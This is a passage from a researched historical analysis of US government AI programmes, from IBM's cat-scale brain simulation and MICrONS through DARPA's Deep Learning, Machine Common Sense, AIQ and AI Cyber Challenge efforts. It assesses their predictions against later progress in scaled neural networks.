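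The work won the Gordon Bell prize for high-performance computing. A few days later, Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Switzerland, sent IBM's chief technology officer an open letter calling the claim a hoax. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes his main objection, that IBM had used "point neurons". A real neuron has branches that process signals on their way to the cell body, and channels in its membrane that control how it fires. A point neuron reduces all this to one simple equation. Markram thought the simulation left out 99.999 per cent of the brain.

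Modha had said before the announcement that the system was less capable than a cat's brain. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain, insisting on "cat-SCALE". Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, also defended the engineering, and was impressed that IBM had spread such a large model over so many processors with only 0.3 per cent variation in their workloads. His department worked for IBM's competitors in SyNAPSE, which makes his praise more credible.

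Markram was right that the model was biologically crude, though, as IBM said, the prize was for computing. More biological detail might not have brought the simulation closer to a cat. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that nobody knew which parts of the brain a model had to reproduce to get cognition. Markram had chosen the neuron as the basic unit, but Olds pointed out that the important one might be smaller. Markram was also too confident in his own approach. *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010) quotes his 2009 claim that a human brain could be built in ten years, and nobody had built one by 2019.

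For AI, the stronger objection is that IBM's network could not hunt, find its way home or do anything else that makes a cat's brain interesting. If every synaptic weight were replaced with a random number, the network would still have a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses. Those counts show how large a network the computer can hold, but the network's abilities depend on how its connections are arranged and weighted.

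IBM's next record shows that a neuron count can mean little. In 2012 Wong and colleagues simulated 530 billion neurons, over five times as many as a human brain has, running about 1,500 times slower than real time. They needed that many neurons because they were aiming for a hundred trillion synapses, and TrueNorth's layout allows only 256 synapses per neuron. They stated that it was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain.

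Richard Granger, a brain researcher at Dartmouth, told IEEE Spectrum that large-brained mammals can do far more than small-brained ones, without severely diminishing returns. But mammals' brains have a lot in common, including ways of learning that work. Adding neurons to an artificial network helps in the same way only if somebody has found a way to train it. Chandler said in 2009 that, to his knowledge, nobody had even simulated a nematode, a worm with about 300 neurons.

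### A map of mouse cortex

IARPA's programme, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), started instead with real brain tissue. In the solicitation, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA is soliciting proposals for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) research*, the agency called the best learning algorithms of the time "brittle". A brain can recognise a whole class of objects after seeing one example, but machines could not, even though the leading neural networks somewhat resembled the cortex. IARPA thought this was "presumably" because the networks and the cortex still differed in the details of how they worked.

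The approach depended on that presumption. A sufficiently detailed map might reveal the important difference if it lay in the fine wiring. But even a perfect map might not help much if the difference lay in how much data the networks had seen, or in how the wiring changes during a lifetime.

IARPA's MICrONS programme was a $100 million effort to reverse-engineer one cubic millimetre of brain, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. The main contractors were the Allen Institute, Baylor College of Medicine, Harvard and Princeton. IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* lists the goals for machine learning: learning from a single example, sorting unlabelled data into groups, and dividing a scene into its objects, all "aiming towards human-like proficiency".

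Researchers first recorded the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while it watched videos. They then cut the same piece of tissue into extremely thin slices, photographed these with electron microscopes, and used software to trace each cell's branches from slice to slice. Finally, they matched the cells in the recordings with the cells in the map to compare what each neuron responded to with what it was connected to. Theorists were meant to extract principles from these comparisons and build them into new algorithms.

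The programme succeeded as neuroscience. GeekWire reported at the end of its five years that the partners had released a map of 200,000 cells from a piece of brain the size of a grain of sand. Other accounts give 100,000 or 120,000, partly because not all brain cells are neurons.

The consortium published its main papers together in April 2025, mostly in *Nature*. They cover recordings from about 75,000 neurons and a reconstruction with roughly half a billion synapses. That is about twice as many synapses as TrueNorth has, and around a tenth as many neurons. One paper showed that neurons which respond to similar features of an image are more likely to connect, even when they are in different visual areas. In another, researchers trained a neural network on the recordings until it could predict how a mouse's neurons would respond to new kinds of images and videos.

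The evidence for better machine learning is much weaker. The clearest example came in 2019, before the map was finished, when a group that included MICrONS researchers at Baylor trained image classifiers to treat two pictures as similar when they evoked similar activity in a mouse's visual neurons. The classifiers kept roughly their normal accuracy on clean images and did substantially better on noisy ones. This made them less brittle, which was the kind of gain IARPA wanted. But the tests used small pictures, and the improvement came from recordings of neural activity and did not require the wiring map, the expensive part of the project.

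The 2025 result about connections is also hard to turn into a new algorithm. It fits an idea from the 1940s, that neurons which are active together strengthen their connections. Designers of neural networks already knew this idea well. A learning rule has to describe how wiring changes, and a map shows only one animal's wiring at one moment. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring map of a nematode since 1986, but, as Chandler said, that had not been enough to simulate the animal. MICrONS also recorded activity, but it had no second map of the same tissue after the mouse had learned something.

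Machine learning clearly helped brain mapping. It traced the cells through the slices of brain tissue and produced the model that predicts the cells' responses.

IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022), a summary sheet, still says that the algorithms "are expected to achieve human-like performance on challenging inference tasks". The sentence may be left over from an earlier version, so it is weak evidence either way. A more basic problem was that the most important analyses appeared about four years after the five-year programme ended, too late for a manager to use them to decide whether the bet on algorithms was working. Meanwhile, machines became much better at learning from a few examples, mainly because companies trained larger networks on more data.

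### Brain-like hardware in 2025 and 2026

Companies train the leading AI models on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips that do huge numbers of ordinary multiplications in parallel. Even researchers who work with spiking networks have mostly run them on GPUs, because GPUs are easy to get and adapt, according to *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025).

Neuromorphic machines have grown since TrueNorth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two, Hala Point and Darwin Monkey, with at least a billion neurons each. A billion is a thousand times as many as IBM's chip had and about a tenth of SyNAPSE's final target. But the review concludes that no neuromorphic chip can run a language model as large as those frontier companies offer. The largest spiking language models demonstrated so far are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the models in ordinary use.

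The results are better for small models on low-power devices. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites an experiment on several of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, in which a language model used up to ten times less energy than on a GPU built for small devices and produced output up to four times as fast. The researchers had compressed the model so each weight could take only three values. These are best cases against modest GPUs, so they do not show how the chips would compare with a data centre. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) treats neuromorphic chips as specialised accelerators, not general replacements for GPUs.

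Training is the harder problem. The usual method makes many tiny adjustments to the weights, each based on how a small change would affect the error. A spike either happens or does not, so a small change in a weight often has no effect and sometimes has a large one. Researchers have ways around this but have not made them work at the scale of the leading models. GPUs can also reduce data movement during training by fetching a weight once and using it on many examples.

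IBM's newer chip, NorthPole, keeps memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, as TrueNorth did, but drops TrueNorth's spikes. Modha's group has used it to run language models that others had already trained. In a 2025 law, Congress listed neuromorphic computing as a whole among the technologies that could enable AGI.

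## Neural networks, the "three waves" and the AI Next campaign, 2004–2023

DARPA made its first major investment in neural networks twenty years before SyNAPSE. In 1987, soon after researchers published practical ways to train networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights, it commissioned a study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It began a two-year exploratory programme in 1988. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, report that early successes led DARPA to extend the work to eight years, and that the networks clearly outperformed older methods at recognising speech, sonar signals and military targets.

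Despite those results, most researchers moved during the 1990s from neural networks to methods such as support vector machines, which came with mathematical guarantees that neural networks lacked. Yann LeCun had built neural networks at Bell Labs that read handwritten cheques. In *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the field's history, he tells Mitchell that neural networks became "the topic of mockery". He thinks his colleagues preferred methods they could analyse to methods that worked better.

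### Robots that learned to see further

Larry Jackel, who had run LeCun's group at Bell Labs, joined DARPA and in 2004 started the Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) programme. According to Scientific American, most robots could then see only about 25 feet ahead, which Jackel compared to driving in dense fog. They often drove into dead ends that a person would have noticed from the start.

DARPA gave each of eight teams two identical robots, about the size of a supermarket trolley, and a working navigation program to improve. LeCun's laboratory, by then at New York University, belonged to one of the teams. About once a month the teams sent in new code, and DARPA's testers ran it on their own robots over courses of about 100 metres that the teams had never seen. The score was a ratio:

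relative speed = speed with the team's code ÷ speed with the original program on the same course

This let DARPA compare a hard course one month with an easy one the next. To reach the second phase, a team had to be 10 per cent faster than the original program in the first phase's final tests. Jackel set this threshold low so that teams could try risky methods that might not be finished in 18 months. All eight teams passed, at 1.2 to 2.2 times the original speed. They were not competing for a limited number of places, so they had less reason to hide their code. In the second phase, according to NIST's *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)*, DARPA suggested that all the teams send their best software to NIST.

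By the time the programme ended in early 2008, under Tom Wagner, the robots were about three times as fast as the original and some could use what they saw 100 metres away. Much of this came from robots learning to recognise safe ground without anyone having to label pictures for them. Two cameras side by side can measure distance well only for nearby objects, but a robot could use those measurements to label nearby patches of ground as safe or blocked, learn what each kind looked like, and then judge distant patches by appearance alone.

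The ratio probably overstated some of the improvements. If the original program drove into a dead end and took a long time to get out, a robot that avoided the dead end could score very well without being much better on open ground. The teams also relied mainly on colour and texture and did not try to recognise objects. LAGR showed that learning helped robots to drive, but not that neural networks were the best way to learn, since they were only one of the methods that teams used.

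### A small bet on deep networks

In April 2009 DARPA announced a programme called Deep Learning. The Register's *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* (2009) quotes the agency's reasoning. The "shallow" methods of the time needed many labelled pictures to learn to recognise a horse, and then had to start almost from scratch to recognise a cow. A network with more layers might form intermediate concepts, such as "furry, four-legged mammals", and would then need far fewer labelled pictures of cows. DARPA expected it to form these concepts from unlabelled pictures. The agency wanted the technology for surveillance, because drones were recording more video than people could watch.

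The research began in 2010. DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020) lists Stanford, New York University, Montreal, Penn State and Berkeley among the places where the programme's researchers worked, but does not name the official who ran it. According to Wired (2010), LeCun and his colleague Rob Fergus had $2 million for four years.

Their software turned a picture of 100 by 100 pixels into 10,000 numbers and passed small "masks" of 9 by 9 weights over it. At each position, this kind of network, called a convolutional network, multiplies each weight in the mask by the number beneath it and adds up the results. Because the network uses the same mask everywhere, a mask that responds to edges will find an edge anywhere in the picture. One mask fits in 92 × 92, or 8,464, positions but has only 81 weights to learn. If each position had its own weight for every pixel, the network would have to learn about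 85 million. Further layers of masks reduced the picture to 256 numbers that identified what was in it.

The programme was very well timed. In 2007 the organisers of a leading machine-learning conference had refused to host a workshop on deep learning, so LeCun and his colleagues held an unofficial one with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Late in 2011 LeCun submitted work on a network that labelled every pixel in a picture to a computer-vision conference. He says that it matched the best existing systems and ran 50 times faster than its nearest rival, but all three reviews were very negative. Less than a year later, a convolutional network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects, with an error rate of about 15 per cent against 26 per cent for the runner-up.

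DARPA overstates its role when it claims that its programme produced many of the techniques behind the later rise of AI. The University of Toronto is not on DARPA's list, and LeCun gives much of the credit for reviving the field to the Canadian institute's programme. The winning network had also learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures. LeCun says that he, Hinton and others had believed a deep network must first train on unlabelled data, but that a few technical changes made this unnecessary. Still, DARPA had judged the field ready when many reviewers had not, and it spent relatively little on it. By 2011 it had awarded 38 times as much for SyNAPSE's brain-like chips as LeCun and Fergus received.

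The argument about horses and cows also looks better now than it did in 2012. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody has to label. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the web. It classified ImageNet pictures about as accurately as a well-known 2015 network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that network had trained on.

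### Launchbury's three waves

By 2017 most AI researchers had accepted deep learning, and DARPA's managers were more interested in what it could not do. Early that year John Launchbury, who directed the agency's Information Innovation Office, gave an influential account that divided AI into three waves and compared them by how well systems could perceive, learn, abstract and reason. The Pentagon's scientific advisers completed *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) at about the same time. The dates below are from *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Highnam, 2018), a set of slides by the agency's deputy director.

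| Wave | Dates | Strength | Weakness, in Launchbury's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written knowledge | 1960s–1980s | Reasons about narrow, well-defined problems | Cannot learn and copes badly with uncertainty |
| Statistical learning | 1990s to 2018 | Recognises patterns and makes predictions from data | Has no sense of context and barely reasons |
| Contextual adaptation | "Emerging" in 2018 | Would build models that explain what it perceives | Researchers had not yet built it |

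Launchbury used handwriting to explain the difference. A statistical system might need 50,000 or more examples to recognise written digits reliably, while a child needs only one or two because the child also learns how a hand moves to make each shape. A program with a model of the pen strokes could learn a new character from very few examples and explain its answer by describing how somebody would have written it.

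He expected statistical learning to remain useful, but did not think larger networks and more data alone would produce systems that understood context. He gave no date for the third wave and no test for whether a system belonged to it. The waves were easy to confuse even at the time. GovCIO Media's *DOD Wants Third-Wave AI Tech* puts a champion Go program in the first wave, although the strongest Go programs had learned the game from data.

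John Everett, another DARPA official, called deep networks "woefully inefficient learners" in *A Protean Technology*, a chapter in a volume for the agency's sixtieth anniversary. He described them as good at finding statistical patterns but not at understanding. An internet search in 2018 could find pictures of cats sitting on suitcases, he wrote, but no AI could work out from a picture whether the cat would fit inside the suitcase. A search for black couches with white legs mostly returned black couches and white couches. He thought the real breakthrough would come when researchers found a way to give machines common sense.

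### AI Next

In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a $2 billion commitment over several years. Alspector and Dietterich give the period as five years, which would be about $400 million a year. The total does not show how much DARPA increased its spending, because it covered existing programmes as well as new ones. At the time, DARPA had about 20 new AI programmes and was using AI in more than 60 programmes altogether. It also set up a faster contracting process, with first awards of up to $1 million and 18 months to get from an idea to a working demonstration.

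Several programmes each addressed a weakness that Launchbury and Everett had described. According to I-Connect007's *Reducing the Data Demands of Smart Machines*, Learning with Less Labels aimed to cut the data needed to build a model by a factor of a million, and to adapt an existing model with hundreds of labelled examples instead of millions. Ted Senator, who managed the SAIL-ON programme, wanted systems that could cope when the world changed. He gave the example of a chess game in which rooks start to move like bishops partway through. A program playing it would have to notice the change, work out what it was, and alter its play.

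### Machine Common Sense

David Gunning, who had managed PAL and BICA, designed Machine Common Sense, and Matt Turek later took it over. The programme had two parts. In one, teams built systems that would acquire common sense roughly as an infant does, starting by learning about objects, places and other people. In the other, researchers trained systems on text and pictures and tested them on questions an ordinary adult could answer.

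The infant tests relied on surprise. Babies tend to look longer at an event they do not expect, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and psychologists use this to study children who cannot yet talk. Instead of measuring looking time, the programme had its systems score videos for plausibility. Each impossible scene was paired with a nearly identical possible one, which the system had to rate higher. A system that guessed would be right half the time. In other tests the system had to act, for example by finding a ball hidden in a simulated room. DARPA based the targets on what children can do at various ages up to 18 months.

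The researchers, unlike the designers of BICA's decathlon, could check the human standard directly by showing babies the same scenes. In 2021 a group at New York University published a set of cartoons in which simple shapes move towards objects. If a shape has repeatedly gone to one of two objects, infants expect it to go to that object again, even after the two objects have swapped places. Neural networks trained on thousands of similar cartoons did no better than chance on this test. An MIT group then did much better with a program built on the assumption that the shapes had goals and moved efficiently towards them. That result supports Launchbury's preference for explicit models, although the group knew what sort of cartoon its program would face.

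Early in 2025 researchers at Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, reported that a network trained to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos scored about 98 per cent on one intuitive-physics test made up of possible and impossible scenes. The network had learned from unlabelled data, with no built-in rules about objects. Later that year Meta published a harder test, on which most models scored close to chance while people were nearly perfect. Models have improved greatly since then, so those scores are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026.

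AI systems reached high scores much faster on the question-answering tests. Some questions followed the style of a well-known puzzle: "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?" Answering requires some knowledge of trophies and suitcases, because grammar alone leaves "it" ambiguous. WinoGrande contains about 44,000 questions of this kind. In HellaSwag, the system chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description, and in PIQA, the better way to do an everyday task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

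| Test | Best model when published, 2019 | GPT-3, 2020 | Unicorn, 2021 | GPT-4, 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 47 | 79 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| WinoGrande | 79 | 78 | 87 | 88 | 94 |
| PIQA | 77 | 83 | 90 | Not reported | 95 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. Unicorn was trained on thousands of questions from each test, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were given at most a few dozen examples in their prompts. HellaSwag's designers also used an older language model to write the wrong answers and kept the ones that fooled the software of the time, which explains part of the low score in 2019. Even so, large language models raised the scores on all three tests.

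Unicorn is especially hard to reconcile with the idea of a third wave. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, whose work on common sense DARPA was helping to fund, took a language model with 11 billion weights that Google had already trained on web text and trained it further on questions about common sense. The model had no explicit representation of objects or people. Within about two years of the programme's start, one of its own groups had come close to human scores by further training a second-wave system.

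Frontier companies have largely stopped reporting scores on these tests, because a model that gets 95 per cent has little room to improve. Newer tests use questions that a model cannot answer by following familiar patterns. SimpleBench, for instance, hides a simple physical or social fact in a question that looks like a standard puzzle. A small group of people averaged 84 per cent on it, while GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, got about 18 per cent, roughly what guessing among the six choices would give. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76 per cent, close enough to the human average that later models may have passed it.

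### Lifelong Learning Machines

DARPA started Lifelong Learning Machines in 2017, before it announced AI Next. Its first manager was Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist from the University of Massachusetts, and Senator later took over. The program focused mainly on catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses the ability to do one task when it learns another.

A network with only two weights can show how this happens. Suppose that

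output = *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂

and that in task A the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. Weights of 1 and 1 do this. In task B the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so training on task B changes only *w*₁, which rises from 1 to 3. The network now gets task B right, but on task A it gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks. The network had enough room for both lessons, but nothing in the training for task B protected what it had learned from task A.

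Training the network on both tasks together will produce the weights 3 and −1. Most training works this way, which is why a system that learns while in use is much harder to build than one that learns everything beforehand. A robot that learns in use might have to store all its past experience and keep retraining on it.

A team at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory worked out measures that applied to all the groups, whose systems variously drove simulated cars, moved around simulated houses and played the computer game StarCraft. Testing alternated with learning, so that the evaluators could follow every skill as new ones arrived. The measures included:

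- **Performance maintenance:** the later score on a task minus the score just after learning it.
- **Forward transfer:** the score on a new task after learning an earlier one, divided by the score on the new task before learning the earlier one.
- **Backward transfer:** the score on an old task after learning a new one, divided by the score before.
- **Relative performance and sample efficiency:** how well and how quickly the system learned, compared with one that trained on that task alone.

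In a hypothetical example, a simulated car scores 80 for driving by day, learns to drive at night, and then scores only 60 by day. Its performance maintenance is −20 and its backward transfer is 0.75. If learning to drive by day had raised its first score at night from 30 to 45, its forward transfer is 1.5. The evaluators needed several measures because a system can do well on one by giving up another. For example, a car that learns nothing new will not forget how to drive by day. PAL's yearly test had measured only what CALO gained in a week, so the loss of a useful skill would have shown up only if it lowered the total.

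One result came from Siegelmann, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias, a neuroscientist who had also worked on MICrONS. They borrowed an idea from the brain, which replays patterns of recent activity during sleep. While learning new material, their network also practised on rough internal versions of what it had seen before, which it generated itself instead of storing old pictures. In 2020 they reported the best results so far, among methods that stored no data, on a standard test in which a network learns 100 kinds of object a few at a time. The pictures were only 32 pixels across, so the result was still far from a robot that could learn while working.

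Larger models still forget old knowledge when they are trained on new tasks. In 2023 researchers trained language models of one to seven billion weights on a series of new tasks and found that the models lost some of their general knowledge and reasoning. Within this range, the larger models tended to lose more. Companies usually deal with this by mixing old material into new training, or by leaving the weights alone and putting new information in the text the model reads before it answers. Both methods work well enough for commercial products, but the second is not learning in the sense that DARPA meant, because the model needs the information supplied again for each task.

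### Was statistical learning enough?

Some tasks that DARPA's researchers thought were beyond current methods were soon achieved. Alspector and Dietterich wrote in 2020 that attempts to learn extended conversation from examples had largely failed, and that self-driving cars had not learned to infer what other drivers wanted. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two years later. By late 2023, Everett's question about the cat and the suitcase was an ordinary one for a chatbot that accepted pictures. The example of the couch with white legs was harder. In a 2022 test, leading systems for matching pictures with text did barely better than chance when two captions used the same words in a different order.

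DARPA therefore appears to have underrated scaling. In June 2020 its account of the Deep Learning programme assigned narrow AI to today, machine common sense to tomorrow and general AI to the future. That same month OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, which answered about four-fifths of the HellaSwag questions correctly. DARPA could have afforded its own test of scaling. Outside estimates put the computing cost of one GPT-3 training run at around $5 million, about a quarter of one per cent of the AI Next budget, although salaries and failed experiments would have added to that. The agency was also familiar with learning from unlabelled data, having argued for it in 2009.

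DARPA's defenders can reply that companies were going to build larger models anyway, and that an agency that tries not to duplicate industry should have spent its money on something else. They can point to problems that scale reduced much less than it reduced errors on HellaSwag, such as networks' vulnerability to small, deliberate changes in a picture. Everett mentions that one such change could make a network mistake a panda for a monkey. In 2024, networks with the best published defence still classified only about 74 per cent of a standard set of small pictures correctly under attack, while good networks classify well over 95 per cent correctly when the pictures are unaltered. DARPA started a programme on this problem in 2019 and took up assurance more broadly after 2023.

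Everett's complaint about inefficient learning also still applies. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child of about 12 has probably heard fewer than 100 million words, so the model used at least a couple of thousand times as much language. Large models can now learn a new task from a handful of examples, fewer than the hundreds that Learning with Less Labels set as its target for adapting a model. But the programme also aimed to build models from a millionth of the data, and companies succeeded by using more.

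The defence justifies DARPA's funding choices better than its predictions. Research on forgetting, robustness and infant common sense was worth funding whether or not language models improved quickly, and the programme helped pay for tests that later showed how much the models had improved. But DARPA's officials had been most specific about common sense in language, where they expected to need a new kind of system, and larger versions of the existing kind solved most of the problem. If they had expected this, they could have begun studying the failures of large language models several years before millions of people were using them.

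Whether the best systems since then still belong to the second wave is partly a matter of definition, and Launchbury never gave a test for telling the second wave from the third. Many of these systems write out intermediate steps, run programs and check their results before answering, so a supporter of his scheme could call them the start of the third wave. A critic could answer that they are still neural networks trained on very large amounts of data.

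## DARPA and IARPA after companies took the lead, 2023–2026

By the time AI Next ended, companies were training the most capable AI systems and spending far more on them than DARPA could. In 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital equipment, mostly servers and data centres. That is 21 times DARPA's enacted budget for fiscal 2026. AI Next cost about $400 million in an average year, and Alphabet's capital spending averaged more than that every two days.

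The comparison is a little unfair, because much of that equipment serves searches, videos and cloud customers rather than AI research. DARPA's AI spending is also hard to measure. If every programme with some AI in it counted in full, Turek's 70 per cent would imply about $3 billion a year, which must be far too high. The price of a single model is easier to compare. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which is at least a quarter of AI Next's annual budget. DARPA could have paid for one such run, but it would soon have needed to pay for a larger one to keep up.

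In his CSIS interview, Turek said that data was also a problem. The Department of Defense holds a great deal of satellite imagery, but companies train on nearly everything people have put on the internet, and he thought the government would struggle to match that. He also pointed out that a company can choose where to use AI first and will start where mistakes do little harm. The military may have to use it wherever an adversary forces it to, including for recommendations about whether to kill someone. DARPA therefore began to look for research that the military needed but companies had little commercial reason to do.

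### AI Forward

DARPA started this search with AI Forward, two workshops in the summer of 2023, one online and one in Boston. Turek described the plan that March in DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’*. Participants would suggest new directions for trustworthy AI, then write short papers on topics that DARPA could fund quickly. The agency had the idea for the workshops before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

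Turek wanted to discuss the theory of how AI systems work, how to engineer them, and how people and machines could work together. He explained the first two by comparing AI with bridges. An engineer who knows the span and the load can break the design into beams, look up what each beam will bear, and be confident that the assembled bridge will stand. He said that AI developers instead build the bridge, drive lorries over it, and try another design if it falls down.

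The bridge analogy illustrates the missing theory well, but it overlooks that an engineer knows roughly what will cross a bridge, while nobody who trains a language model knows what its users will ask. Turek recognised this when he said that developers build large models first and work out afterwards what the models can do. He still put ChatGPT in the second of DARPA's three waves of AI, and he had yet to see a successful example of the third.

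### AI Quantified: can mathematics guarantee a capability?

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the solicitation for a programme usually called AIQ, asked for proposals to test the hypothesis that mathematical methods, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI model is able to do. DARPA called existing methods ad hoc and said they dealt only with the simplest capabilities.

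Part of DARPA's case concerned "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. DARPA wrote that these had been shown to result from badly chosen scores, citing Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose an answer takes ten independent steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. Raising that chance from 50% to 70% lifts the average score from about 0.1% to only 3%, but raising it from 70% to 90% lifts the score to about 35%.

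| Accuracy on each step | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The score on each step improves by less than a quarter from top to bottom, while the score on whole answers rises more than eightfold. A reader who saw only the second column might think that the model had suddenly acquired a new ability. DARPA overstated the point, though, because an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one, as when a single wrong turn in a route would keep a convoy from reaching its destination.

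AIQ divides the problem of measuring capability into three levels:

| Level | What the theory should predict | How DARPA planned to check |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problem | The model's score on problems near those already tested | Hide some results and predict them from the rest |
| Class of problems | Its responses across a coherent kind of task, including tasks that combine abilities | Compare predictions with results, by language ability, type of problem and subject |
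| Natural class | Which design of model suits a given class | Name in advance the model that will do best |

At the first level, one of the tools DARPA suggested is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. If *f*(*x*) is the model's score on problem *x*, the condition is

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *K* × distance(*x*, *y*)

for some constant *K*. Say that *K* is 2 and the model scores 0.9 on a problem that the evaluators have tested. On any problem within a distance of 0.1, it must then score at least 0.7. That is a real guarantee about a problem nobody has tried. The trouble is finding a useful distance and a small enough *K*. Adding the word "not" to an order hardly changes the text but reverses the meaning, and if the model's score can collapse over such a short distance, *K* has to be so large that the guarantee is worthless.

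At the second level, researchers have to work out how abilities combine. If a task needs three skills, the model applies each correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the model should succeed at the task 73 per cent of the time. But errors are often not independent, since one misread instruction can spoil all three skills.

The third level instead involves comparing models on a given capability. DARPA's example is whether Llama, a family of models from Meta, or Microsoft's much smaller phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning. Always picking the larger model might work quite well without any theory, so a theory should have to beat that rule as well as guessing.

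DARPA planned two phases of 18 months each. The first covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of design. If work began on 15 January 2025, the start date DARPA gave for budgeting, the first phase would end in July 2026 and the second in January 2028. Mathematicians and statisticians develop the theory, and separate teams test it at scale on Llama and at least one other model, such as an image generator. No organisation may do both, which avoids a weakness of the 1976 speech tests, in which each group evaluated its own system. DARPA also planned to "close" the open models by training them further, presumably so that nobody could study the exact weights beforehand.

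The clearest target is for first-level predictions to fall within 5 per cent of the measured value. This is quite hard to meet on a small test. If a model's true success rate is 80 per cent, the allowed error is 4 percentage points either way. On a test of 100 questions, chance would push the measured score outside that range about a third of the time, even if the theory predicted the true rate exactly. Reducing this to one time in twenty takes nearly 400 questions.

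The same target is much too loose for very reliable systems. A theory might predict 99 per cent success for a system that succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The prediction passes because it is within 5 per cent, but the system fails five times as often as predicted. Turek had said he wanted AI that people could bet their lives on, and for that purpose DARPA would do better to set a target for the failure rate.

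DARPA chose open models because the mathematics may need access to a model's weights, which companies usually keep secret for their best systems. But the models it named will be more than three years old by January 2028. A theorem about every model of a certain design would still be useful then, but a formula that fits only phi-2 would not.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

AIQ studies models that companies have released, and in the AI Cyber Challenge DARPA had competitors build on such models. The programme manager Perri Adams designed the contest, which offered prizes for software that could find and repair security flaws in open-source programs, particularly those that hospitals, utilities and other critical services depend on. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic provided access to their models. Turek told CSIS that in return the companies would learn about a use for their products that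 they might not have considered.

The organisers planted flaws in real programs so that they could measure the results. In the semi-final, in August 2024, the teams found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 per cent. In the final, a year later at the DEF CON hackers' conference in Las Vegas, the seven teams' systems together found 54 planted flaws, about four-fifths of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied 11 repairs for those. The finalists' systems worked without human help, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

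Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million. The finalists then released their software for anyone to use.

The 18 genuine flaws are the best evidence that the systems were useful, because nobody had designed those flaws to be found. The figure of 54 counts every flaw that at least one of seven systems found, but a hospital would probably install only one system, which might find fewer.

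Turek had guessed in 2024 that good entries would combine language models with older, more rule-bound ways of analysing software, and he was largely right. Most of the leading systems used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. A language model could suggest promising inputs, or read the crash report and write a repair, which the organisers' tests could then check. Theori relied much more heavily on language models and still came third, so the contest left unclear how necessary the older methods were.

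It also could not separate the teams' contribution from the companies'. Between the semi-final and the final, teams had a year to improve their systems, but the models improved in the same year and the test problems changed. DARPA could have measured the difference by running each finalist's old system with the new models, and its new system with the old models, on the same flaws. (Trail of Bits said that it had used only cheaper models that do not reason at length before answering. If so, its second place suggests that the software around the model mattered a lot.)

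This may not have been a serious defect for DARPA, which wanted repaired software more than a scientific result. It got a set of working systems for about $30 million in prizes over the whole contest, without training a model of its own. But an agency that builds on companies' models can less credibly claim to have predicted the outcome. DARPA had no control over whether the models kept improving, and if they had stopped in 2024, the final might have gone very differently.

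### Mathematics, and the case for formal reasoning

In 2025 DARPA announced Exponentiating Mathematics, which aims to speed up pure mathematics by building an AI "co-author". The programme addresses two main technical problems. The first is decomposition, which means breaking a hard problem into smaller statements, called lemmas, that the system can prove separately and reuse. The second is translating between mathematicians' ordinary prose and a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step.

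The second problem is harder than it sounds because a mathematician may write that a result "clearly" follows and leave out a page of working, which somebody must supply before Lean will accept the proof. Lean can then check the argument without a referee, but a person must still check that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means.

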